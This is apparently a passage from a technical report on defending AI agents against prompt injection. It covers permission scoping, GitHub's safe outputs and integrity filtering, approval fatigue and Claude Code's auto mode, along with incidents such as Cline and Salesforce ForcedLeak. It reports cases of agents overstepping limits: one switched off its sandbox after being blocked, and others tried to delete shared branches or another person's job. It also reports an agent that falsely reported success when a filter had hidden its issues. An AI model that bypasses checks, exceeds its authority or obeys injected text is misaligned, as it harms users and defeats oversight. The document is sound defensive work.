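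Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, see the same problem in coding agents. The software around the model has all the user's privileges, while the model chooses the file names and commands they apply to. If hostile text influences the choice, the software still acts with the user's full authority. They call this ambient authority because naming a resource is enough to act on it. The classic remedy is a capability, an unforgeable authorisation that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Hardy's user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one to the compiler.

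### Ways to narrow permissions

The simplest limit is read-only access. Anthropic notes that owners can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to live data. Read-only access stops an agent from changing records but not from disclosing them. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, point out that a backup can restore a deleted file but nothing can undo a disclosure.

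Owners can also limit the tokens an agent uses to identify itself to a service. CoSAI recommends creating a credential for each task and revoking it automatically when the task ends. In the Hugging Face incident, a fixed database password and a reusable network key increased the damage. A short-lived token is less useful to someone who steals it, but a hijacked agent can still misuse its token during the task.

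More precise rules cover both the tool and its arguments (the values the agent passes to it). They matter most for a shell, because permission to run any command is close to permission to do anything the user can do. Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test that accepts or rejects the arguments. A call to tool *t* with arguments *a* may run only if the agent has a capability whose *e* matches the effect of *t* and whose *φ* accepts *a*. For example, a write capability for the source folder lets an agent fix a bug there but not change the project's settings elsewhere.

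The test has to examine what a call would do, because the same action can be written in many ways. CoSAI cites research in which Claude Code ran a forbidden program through an alternative path because the rule covered only one path. When the sandbox blocked the alternative path, the agent switched the sandbox off, so the owner also has to keep the policy's settings out of the agent's reach. CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, checks where a path actually leads, as a sandbox should, and examines each part of a compound command separately.

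Many coding agents let users sort actions into those the agent may take freely, those it must ask about and those it must never take. UT Austin recommends sorting them by how easily the user could reverse them. An agent could then read and edit files in the project freely, since version control can undo an edit, but would have to ask before installing packages or publishing anything. Network access would stay off except for approved hosts.

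These lists tend to loosen as people use them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python's, which in practice permits nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

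An agent may also pass work to other agents. Under CoSAI's rule, delegated authority may narrow at each step but never grow. In the notation above, a capability with test *φ′* is no broader than one with test *φ* if both have the same effect and *φ* accepts every argument that *φ′* accepts. CoSAI wants a system further down the chain to refuse the call if it cannot express the narrower limit.

An attack on the coding agent Cline shows how authority can spread between agents without such a rule. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in an issue title, then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Grith, in a blog post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), compares this to the confused deputy problem. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromised Cline passed that authority to a separate agent they had never evaluated.

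### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub combines several of these limits in Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub Actions, its service for automating work on a project. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. The design therefore has the agent propose changes and a separate program make them. If the maintainers ran the issue-sorting agent this way, a run would go as follows:

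1. The agent starts with read-only access to the project and reads the new issue through GitHub's connector.
2. To add a label or comment, it calls a second connector called safe outputs. This connector checks that the request has the right structure and saves it to a file. Nothing changes on the site yet.
3. After the agent exits, a separate job opens the file. It rejects any type of change the maintainers have not allowed and enforces a maximum number of each type. It also cleans the text, for instance by removing secrets and unwanted web addresses.
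4. The job carries out the remaining changes with write permissions that the agent never had.

GitHub's example of a limit on number is a maximum of three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, also limits whose record the agent may change, which the gym's booking system did not. By default, the software takes the issue number from the event that started the run. The agent can choose a different issue only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed any target.

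The separation means the agent exits before its changes take effect, so it cannot check the results. GitHub partly works around this with temporary identifiers, which let an agent refer to an issue that does not exist yet. A preview mode shows the proposed changes without making them.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. A hijacked issue-sorting agent could mislabel the issue it was reading, but not relabel the entire project. A per-run limit also does not cap the total number of errors across runs. If every new issue starts a run, a stranger who files a hundred issues gets a hundred chances to cause a small error. GitHub's filters on whose content the agent reads address that problem, but they are a form of input restriction.

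### Predicting what a task needs

The maintainers can write these rules by hand because the issue-sorting agent does the same job every day. A general coding assistant gets a different request each time, so researchers have tried to generate the rules automatically. In Progent, a language model writes rules on tool names and arguments, and ordinary code checks each tool call against them. The model may suggest changes during the task, and Progent automatically applies those that narrow the agent's permissions but requires approval for those that widen them. MiniScope starts from the permission groups that applications already have, and asks the user to grant permissions much as a phone does.

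CapScope sets the maximum permissions before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. A separate language model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a limit that later text cannot raise. Each agent working on the task then gets its own set of permissions within that limit.

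Separate permission sets matter because a single policy for the whole task must permit everything any agent needs. Suppose one agent runs a project's tests and another fixes the code. If the test output contains a hostile instruction to change a security key in the source code, a shared policy will allow the change, since the second agent needs to edit that code. Under CapScope, the agent that read the instruction can run tests but cannot edit anything.

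Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. Four agents worked on each repair: an orchestrator assigned the work, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code and a verifier reran the tests. The researchers injected an instruction into one of five locations, such as the project's README file or its test output. Following it meant doing something that looked like routine maintenance but was not part of the repair. The researchers ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of rules, which gave 75 runs per set.

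| Rules | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project operations that the list did not mention. A policy written for the task helped, and separate permissions helped much more. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a file in which a project gives standing instructions to coding agents. Attacks through that file succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with the single task policy and in 3 of 15 under CapScope. The model still proposed the attacker's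 action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, but the permission check stopped most of these actions.

CapScope completed as many repairs as the single task policy and four fewer than the unrestricted agents. In two of its seven failures, the predicted ceiling left out the patcher's permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the workflow did not pass it to the patcher. The remaining three runs had fixed the bug but ran out of time. The added time was a bigger drawback than the lost repairs, and it arose partly because the model often repeated calls that CapScope had refused. A user could have stopped the repeated calls, but none was present in the experiment.

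These results come from one model making small repairs, and the necessary permissions would be harder to predict in large projects. The experiment also used the same injected text under all four sets of rules, so it does not measure how CapScope would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

Permissions can also be too broad because a project's instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, request more than a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests for this. A language model first turns a file's instructions into a list of permissions. The system runs the agent on a task with the full list, then repeats the task once for each permission with only that permission removed. If the results pass the same tests with and without the permission, and removing it actually reduced the agent's access, the system classes the permission as unnecessary for that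 task and flags the file as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, averaging $0.22 and 44 seconds per file. Every test used the same task, renaming one function in a Python program. This task needs almost no access beyond the file being edited, so an unnecessary upload is easy to identify. Publishing a new version of the program would be harder to judge because it may require uploads. Aletheia also tests permissions one at a time, so if two editing tools can do the same job, it may classify each as unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

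### Permitted tools with an attacker's arguments

An attacker may not need an extra tool if the agent already has one that can carry out the attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an injected message tells the agent to send $100 to another account. A rule that permits the payment tool permits both transfers, and so does a limit on the amount.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by checking where each sensitive argument came from. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a set of capabilities. Each capability specifies whether an argument must match a value in the request, must come from a particular field of a particular source, or can be chosen by the agent. It can also limit when in the task the agent may make the call, and how many times. Ordinary code checks every call against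 these limits. In the payment example, it would accept the account number in the bill and reject the one in the message.

In ToolFence, a separate language model reviews calls that the original plan did not cover and can grant new permissions. This keeps the agent useful when a task turns out to need an extra step, but ToolFence still depends partly on a model's judgement.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted injections, ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. Without attacks, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% with no defence. A filter that only restricted which tools the agent could use let 1.5% of attacks succeed and cut task completion to 48.3%. On a sample of these tasks, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended one. CaMeL, an earlier system that uses a custom interpreter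 to track where data came from, took almost 13 times as long.

Li and colleagues removed individual parts of ToolFence one at a time to measure what each contributed. In one set of tests on the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. Without the argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%. Removing the ability to grant new permissions barely changed the attack success rate, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence at all. Strict rules fixed in advance can therefore prevent more tasks from being completed than the attacks do.

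In another experiment, Li and colleagues collected calls that a permission system should reject and tested how many got through as they added limits one by one. On simulated banking tasks, a rule on tools alone let through 89% of these calls. Adding a rule on the source of each argument reduced this to 85%, then a rule on the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The size of each drop depends largely on the mix of calls the researchers chose. They deliberately added many that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier action, which may be why the source rule seems to contribute little here.

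The few calls that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. The number came from an approved source, so a rule about sources could not identify it as false.

### When the necessary permissions are enough to do harm

The most serious objection to permission scoping is that a task may require every permission an attacker needs, as the payment to the false landlord shows. An assistant that answers e-mail has to read private messages and send new ones, which is enough to send the private messages to a stranger. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality, because an agent can combine a permitted read with a permitted write to move data. A permitted command can also run hostile code. For example, the usual program for running Python tests loads files from the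 project, so that program also needs a sandbox.

Harm of this kind doesn't require an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A rule that allowed the agent to delete branches and cancel jobs would have allowed both mistakes.

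Permission scoping can address part of this objection because tasks often need much less than a tool permits. The e-mail assistant might only need to reply to people who have written to the user, so limiting its recipients to those people would stop it from writing to an unknown address. The maintainers can restrict the issue-sorting agent to the issue that started the run. Such rules work when someone can specify the important details before the agent starts.

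Permission limits work less well when the agent has to find out what to do from the material it reads. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that e-mails the user a login code with instructions for entering it. The agent has to follow those instructions to finish the task, even though a third party wrote them. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful step look necessary.

The results for long tasks fit this explanation. ToolFence stopped every injection on AgentDojo, but on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an injection over several records that the agent reads during a long task, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max and 38.3% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B still succeeded. Without a defence, the rates were 76.3% and 82.1%. The improvement is large, but the remaining rates are far too high for an agent that controls money or private files. Some attacks succeeded partly because the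 reviewing model accepted the harmful action as part of the workflow and granted permissions that were too broad.

Logs may not reveal such an attack afterwards either. Anthropic observes that when a hijacked agent leaks data through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Human approval

If nobody can write a precise rule in advance, the owner can require the agent to ask before it acts, with each approval covering a single call. ASD recommends this after the gym incident, particularly when an agent deals with outside services or when its actions could affect other people. An approval step would have given the gym customer a chance to refuse the cancellation.

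Approval protects people only if they read what they are approving. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. But users see many safe requests before a dangerous one appears, and people who approve almost everything tend to stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

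Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

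The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, and most testers missed the dangerous command even near the start.

One response is to ask users fewer questions. Claude Code's sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%. Another is to ask about larger decisions. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions but 39% of its proposed plans, which suggests that they exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work. UT Austin's slides recommend saving prompts for actions that reach outside the computer or cannot be undone.

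Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This lets them concentrate on signs of trouble. However, they have to notice a problem before the agent finishes a harmful action, which is harder when several agents work at once.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue is auto mode, which has another model review Claude Code's actions. Ordinary rules still handle routine cases, so the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without review. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

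A fast classifier examines the remaining actions and passes anything suspicious to a slower check that reasons about it. Both see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a web page does not reach them directly. If they block a call, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

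In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. It blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. The second figure is much more reliable because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls, while the first comes from only 52 real overeager actions. The measured miss rate was 17%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

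Auto mode did much better than people in the later study. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected six that it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

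Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found remaining gaps in the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, which reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7% across the whole set. Apollo had designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

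In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the latest Claude models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so there was little room for improvement. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex gave it full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

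Automatic approval therefore seems better than the hurried human approval it usually replaces, but the model can still misjudge an action. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox. The company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

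## Restricting an agent to trusted inputs

Claude Code's auto mode keeps tool results away from the model that reviews the agent's actions. Input restriction protects the agent itself in a similar way. Software outside the agent's model removes any input that the allowlist does not cover before it enters the agent's context.

### The argument for input restriction

The argument has two premises:

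1. Prompt injection requires hostile text in the agent's context.
2. Hostile text comes only from untrusted sources.

If both are true, nobody can inject instructions into an agent that reads only trusted sources.

Prompt injection requires hostile text by definition. The argument also assumes that such text comes only from untrusted sources, and it fails if that is untrue. It further assumes that the software applies the allowlist to every route into the context. The issue-sorting agent receives a new issue when a run starts, and it reads more text whenever it searches older issues or opens a file. A filter on searches alone would let the new issue through.

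Input restriction also prevents a kind of manipulation that involves no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls it judgement manipulation and gives the example of an agent that reviews a submitted paper. The agent must read the paper to assess it, so the text can sway the assessment without posing as a command. Someone could also exaggerate a trivial bug so that the issue-sorting agent marks it urgent. The agent could be misled this way even if it ignored every injected instruction, but not if it never read the report.

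### Egress allowlists and content filters

An egress allowlist cannot replace an input allowlist. GitHub runs an issue-sorting agent called Auto-Triage Issues on the project that develops its Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), the agent labels issues several times a day with nobody checking its work, and a proxy limits its outbound traffic to github.com and some approved defaults. The proxy makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send data to an attacker's server, but it doesn't block hostile issues, because every issue on the site comes from an approved address. Restricting which issues the agent may read requires a separate filter.

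The two controls can overlap when one tool both reads and sends. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a list of domains from which Claude may retrieve pages. A request for a page can carry private data in the web address, so the list also limits where the tool can send data, and Anthropic recommends it to customers worried about leaks. The tool also fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which stops the model from composing its own. Neither limit would apply to requests an agent made another way, such as through a shell.

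Content filters also differ from trusted-input restrictions, because they examine what a text contains rather than who wrote it. GitHub (2025) added both kinds of defence in one update to its official connector. The filter, called content sanitisation, removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text from issues and proposed code changes. The restriction, called lockdown mode, hides content written by people outside the project's team. If an outsider wrote a hostile instruction in plain, visible English, sanitisation would leave it in place. Lockdown mode would hide it, but would also hide a useful bug report from the same person.

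*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that content filtering becomes a contest with attackers, who can rephrase an instruction, split it between several fields or surround it with harmless text. It adds that maintainers must keep deciding how strict a filter can be before it blocks too much legitimate content. Filtering by author avoids that decision but requires maintainers to decide whom to trust.

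### Websites, connectors, authors and single items

Owners can choose how broadly to grant trust. With Anthropic's web fetch tool, they grant it by website. In each request, a customer can list either the domains Claude may read or the domains it may not, but not both. An entry covers the site's subdomains, and the customer can narrow it to one section of the site. The issue-sorting agent's maintainers could use such an entry to allow the documentation for a library their project uses.

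An organisation can also approve connectors. Administrators of Claude Cowork, for example, choose which local connectors employees may run. This controls which software and services the agent can use, but a single service may carry text from thousands of people. In the case Willison described, the connector was GitHub's own, and the danger came from the public issues it delivered.

An owner can also trust individual authors rather than whole domains. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, maintainers can list trusted users, such as a contractor who is not formally part of the project. They can also endorse a single issue or comment, without trusting its author in general, by adding a label chosen for the purpose. Trusting smaller units lets the owner admit more useful content without opening the agent to everyone, but it takes more work, because somebody has to read each item before endorsing it,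 while a list of domains may need little attention for months.

### Lockdown mode

Lockdown mode was GitHub's first tool for filtering an agent's inputs by author. It does not affect private projects. In public projects, it passes on content only from people with push access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly. If the agent requests an issue written by anyone else, the connector returns an error. If it requests the comments on an issue, the connector leaves out those from people without push access.

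GitHub also recommends lockdown mode for keeping out spam, in addition to prompt injection. Attackers can flood a public project with spam issues, which fill the agent's context with noise and use up its owner's credits.

The Japanese technology company Classmethod tested lockdown mode on one of GitHub's public projects in *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). The tester retrieved an outsider's issue in full with the mode off and received an error with it on. The connector also refused an issue whose author the tester believed had push access. The error messages suggest that the connector could not look up the author's permissions because the tester was not a member of the project. Refusing content when the check fails is the safe choice, but it makes lockdown mode a poor fit for agents that read other people's projects.

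A single trust threshold also suits few jobs. GitHub advised maintainers to switch lockdown mode off for agents that sort issues, detect spam or report on a project's public activity, since these must read content from everyone. Until March 2026, Agentic Workflows could turn the mode on automatically. GitHub announced in its *Weekly Update* (2026) that a March 17 release had replaced automatic lockdown with integrity filtering, which offers several thresholds.

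### Five levels of integrity

GitHub Next describes integrity filtering as the counterpart of safe outputs, which limit what an agent can change. When the agent calls a GitHub tool, a gateway between the agent and GitHub gives each item in the result an integrity label, which records how far the item's origin is trusted. The gateway then removes every item below the workflow's minimum level from the result, logs what it removed and passes the rest to the model. GitHub also filters what set-up steps fetch before the agent starts. At that stage it applies the minimum level and the list of permitted projects, but not the lists of blocked and trusted users.

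The table lists the five levels and what the issue-sorting agent would miss if its maintainers set each one as the minimum for a public project.

| Level | Content at this level | Issues the agent would never read |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the project's default branch | All of them, since nobody can merge an issue |
| Approved | Content from owners, members, collaborators and recognised bots; everything in private projects | Those from outside the team, unless a maintainer has made an exception |
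| Unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors | Those from people with no record of contributing |
| None | Content from everyone else | Only those from blocked users |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked | Not available as a minimum; GitHub always hides this content |

The merged level would make the issue-sorting agent useless, but it suits an agent that tidies up existing code, which does not need to read anything the maintainers have not accepted. GitHub Next recommends the approved level for agents that update documentation. Approved is also the default for public projects, and under that default the issue-sorting agent would sort only the team's own reports. Private projects have no filter by default.

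The unapproved level is GitHub's usual recommendation for sorting issues, but it excludes more people than its name suggests. GitHub bases the levels on an author's recorded association with the project. In Classmethod's test, the outsider's issue had the association "none", which puts it at the lowest level that an agent can ever read. A user who reports a crash but has never contributed to the project will probably be at that level too. At the unapproved setting, the agent would therefore read reports from people who have worked on the code but miss many from people who only use it.

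GitHub's guidance is inconsistent. Its *Example* guide to maintaining a project recommends an agent called Repo Assist as the first reader of new issues, partly because it sees everything, so nothing is silently ignored. The same guide sets Repo Assist to the "unapproved" level, at which the gateway removes issues from people with no association with the project. An earlier version of GitHub's reference manual lists issue-sorting bots among the agents that might need the "none" level, and tells owners to add other safeguards if they use that level.

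### Rules for reading and writing

The levels rest on a formal model called decentralised information flow control. Every agent and every resource carries a secrecy label, which records where data came from, and an integrity label, which records how trustworthy it is. Each label is a set of tags. Write *S* for a secrecy label and *I* for an integrity label, with *a* for the agent and *r* for the resource. GitHub Next gives two rules:

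- The agent may read the resource only if *S*ᵣ ⊆ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊇ *I*ₐ.
- The agent may write to the resource only if *S*ᵣ ⊇ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊆ *I*ₐ.

To read a resource, an agent must have clearance for every secrecy tag on it, and the resource must have every integrity tag the agent requires. A resource at a higher trust level also has the integrity tags of the levels below. An agent whose minimum is set to "approved" therefore requires the tags "none", "unapproved" and "approved". A past contributor's issue has only the first two, so the gateway removes it. A merged commit has all three and one more, so it meets the integrity requirement.

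The write rule limits where an agent may write according to its inputs. An agent that has read a private project may write only to places with the same secrecy tag, so it may not post to a public issue. An agent that accepts contributors' text may not alter anything that requires a higher level of trust.

GitHub records the labels but does not yet enforce the secrecy rules. Integrity filtering could prevent the leak in Willison's example by hiding the stranger's public issue, but it would not stop the agent from publishing private material if the instruction arrived some other way.

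The integrity half of these rules closely follows a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977 for military computer systems. Biba wanted to protect important data from sabotage, including indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program reads bad data and then damages something valuable. In the strict version of the model, every program *s* and object *o* has an integrity level *i*. A program may read an object only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), and may modify it only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*). GitHub's rules compare sets instead of levels.

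Biba acknowledged that the strict rule puts many objects out of a program's reach, and he also described looser policies. One lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match the least trusted thing it has read. Another, the ring policy, restricts only what a program may modify. According to Purdue University's teaching slides, this policy relies on programs processing their inputs correctly, whatever those inputs contain. That may be a reasonable assumption for a carefully checked payroll program, but prompt injection shows that it is unsafe for a language model. This is a reason to control what an agent reads as well as what it changes.

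In GitHub's system, one component compares labels without interpreting the tags. A separate piece of code, called a guard, is written specifically for GitHub and assigns the tags. To cover another service, such as the project-tracking tool Jira, developers would write a new guard and leave the comparison unchanged. This makes the rules easier to extend, but the protection depends on each guard correctly identifying who wrote what.

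### How maintainers raise and lower labels

The gateway first gives an item a base level from its author's association, whether it has been merged and whether the project is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the maintainers have blocked the author, the item becomes blocked.
2. If the item carries a refusal label, it drops to none.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item rises to at least approved.
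4. If the item carries an approval label, it rises to at least approved.
5. Otherwise it keeps its base level.

Suppose the issue-sorting agent can read only reports with a trust level of at least "approved", and a stranger reports a crash. The report starts at "none", so the agent cannot read it. A maintainer checks the report and adds an approval label, and the agent can read it on its next run. If a second maintainer suspects that the report describes a security flaw and adds a refusal label, it drops back to "none" and the agent can no longer read it. If the maintainers block the author, no label can make the report readable again.

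Projects can also let maintainers change an item's level with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises the item to approved, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to none. When maintainers disagree, the disapproval takes precedence. GitHub Next gives an order of precedence that includes reactions, in which a disapproval also overrides trusted users and approval labels, and a block overrides everything. A mistaken refusal leaves an issue unsorted, while a mistaken approval might let an attacker in.

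### The cost in usefulness

An agent that has to read strangers' messages cannot do its job if it reads only messages from trusted authors. Approval labels do not solve this for the issue-sorting agent, because a maintainer who has read a report closely enough to approve it could usually have sorted it too. The same applies to an assistant that answers customers' e-mails or screens job applications. GitHub acknowledges in its account of the security design that agents "must consume untrusted inputs".

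GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for March 19, two days after the new default arrived, counted 1,543 removals by the filter in 52 runs on the Agentic Workflows project. Auto-Triage Issues and an agent that moderates comments and issues accounted for 80% of them. The report for April 1 counted 439 removals in 13 runs, 54% of them from Auto-Triage Issues. Some agents tried and failed to read the same two issues in nearly every run.

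Based on the tags in these logs, lowering the minimum from approved to unapproved would have restored only 14% of the removed items in March and 22% in April. Tags accumulate, and although all the removed items carried the none tag, only these also carried the unapproved tag. The other 78% to 86% would have stayed hidden at unapproved, the level that GitHub recommends for sorting issues.

These figures count removals, so one issue that an agent requests twenty times counts twenty times. They do not measure how many useful reports went unsorted or how much work the maintainers had to do instead. Both reports cover only two days of activity. The number had fallen by May 13, when GitHub's *[security-observability] Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) recorded 23 removals, 19 of them from an issue-sorting agent. Changes in settings may explain part of the fall. GitHub's *[integrity-audit]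 Integrity Filtering Audit* (2026) found in April that the moderation agent was running at the none level, which in effect removed input restriction for that agent. This was apparently deliberate, because a moderator has to read every issue.

Filtering can also mislead an agent about the state of a project. GitHub traced two bugs to the agent seeing the same empty list whether the filter had hidden every item or there were none to begin with. In one case, the filter hid an issue that a user had assigned an agent to work on. The agent concluded that there were no open issues, sorted some unrelated ones and reported success. In the other, Repo Assist could not find a monthly summary it had written, so it created a duplicate. The proposed fix is to tell the agent how many results the filter has hidden, and to return an error when the agent requests a single hidden item.

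The same problem may explain a success that GitHub reported in its March update. On the morning of March 18, Auto-Triage Issues found no open issues in the project and posted a message saying so. GitHub did not mention the filter, but the new default had shipped the day before, and the next day's log recorded more than a thousand removals from lists of issues. When an agent reports that there is nothing to do, its owner should check the log of removed items before believing it. GitHub Next suggests starting at the approved level, reading that log and adjusting the minimum if the agent needs to see more.

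Research systems that track the origin of data can also complete fewer tasks as a result, though their design is different. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL, the system with a custom interpreter, completes half as many of AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks when its policy checks are on. The paper's own agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Restrictions based on origin therefore do not always reduce task completion so much, at least when the user's request already determines most of what the agent should do.

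Other designs reduce this drawback by letting an agent use untrusted content without reading it. *Trident* (2026) treats free text as untrusted by default and gives the model that plans the task only a reference to it. A second model can extract the amount from an invoice, and the system can put that amount into a payment, up to a cap, without showing the planner the invoice. The planner can also receive an answer from a limited set of options, and the system keeps a budget for how much information it discloses this way. A similar arrangement might suit the issue-sorting agent, since it only has to choose one of ten labels. A hostile report could still cause the wrong label, but the model with access to the other tools would never read it. This would not work when the maintainers ask the agent to run the project's code and check whether a bug is real, because the agent needs the details of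 the report to do that.

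## How trusted inputs turn out to be unsafe

Input restriction works only if hostile text never comes from a source on the allowlist. But trusted systems store text written by strangers, attackers deceive trusted people, and vendors change tools after an owner has approved them. People and agents also copy untrusted text into trusted places.

### Strangers' words in trusted systems

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer and sales records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. Its Web-to-Lead feature adds a form to a company's public website. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, people such as conference attendees fill in the form, and the software saves their answers in the customer database as a lead, or possible customer.

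The security company Noma found that a stranger could use this form to hijack an agent. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. In its demonstration, Noma put instructions for the agent in the form's description field. They had no effect until an employee made a routine request for Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's, collected e-mail addresses from the database and sent them to an outside server. The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on a standard scale.

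The employee was authorised to make the request, and the text came from the company's own database. An input allowlist that included the database would have let through everything in it, including the stranger's instructions.

Salesforce's allowlist restricted where data could go, but not what the agent could read. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) explains that the list included an expired domain, which anyone could have bought for as little as $5 and used to receive the data. Salesforce had assumed that it still controlled the domain.

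Salesforce took back the domain and tightened its limits on output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from September 8, 2025, agents could link to or call only outside addresses that a company's administrators had approved. Salesforce presented this as protection for customers' data "after a successful prompt injection", so it expected some injections to succeed. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 also announced that agents would ask for confirmation before certain standard actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. These are all containment measures, since strangers could still write in the form and agents could still read what they wrote.

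A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs attacked Agentforce through the same kind of form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that their attack, SalesBleed, got around the new output control by sending data through DNS. In the demonstration, the agent disclosed company names and deal sizes. Salesforce closed that route on August 18, 2026, again with a fix to the output. Until then, customers who relied on the 2025 fix were exposed to anyone who found another way to get data out.

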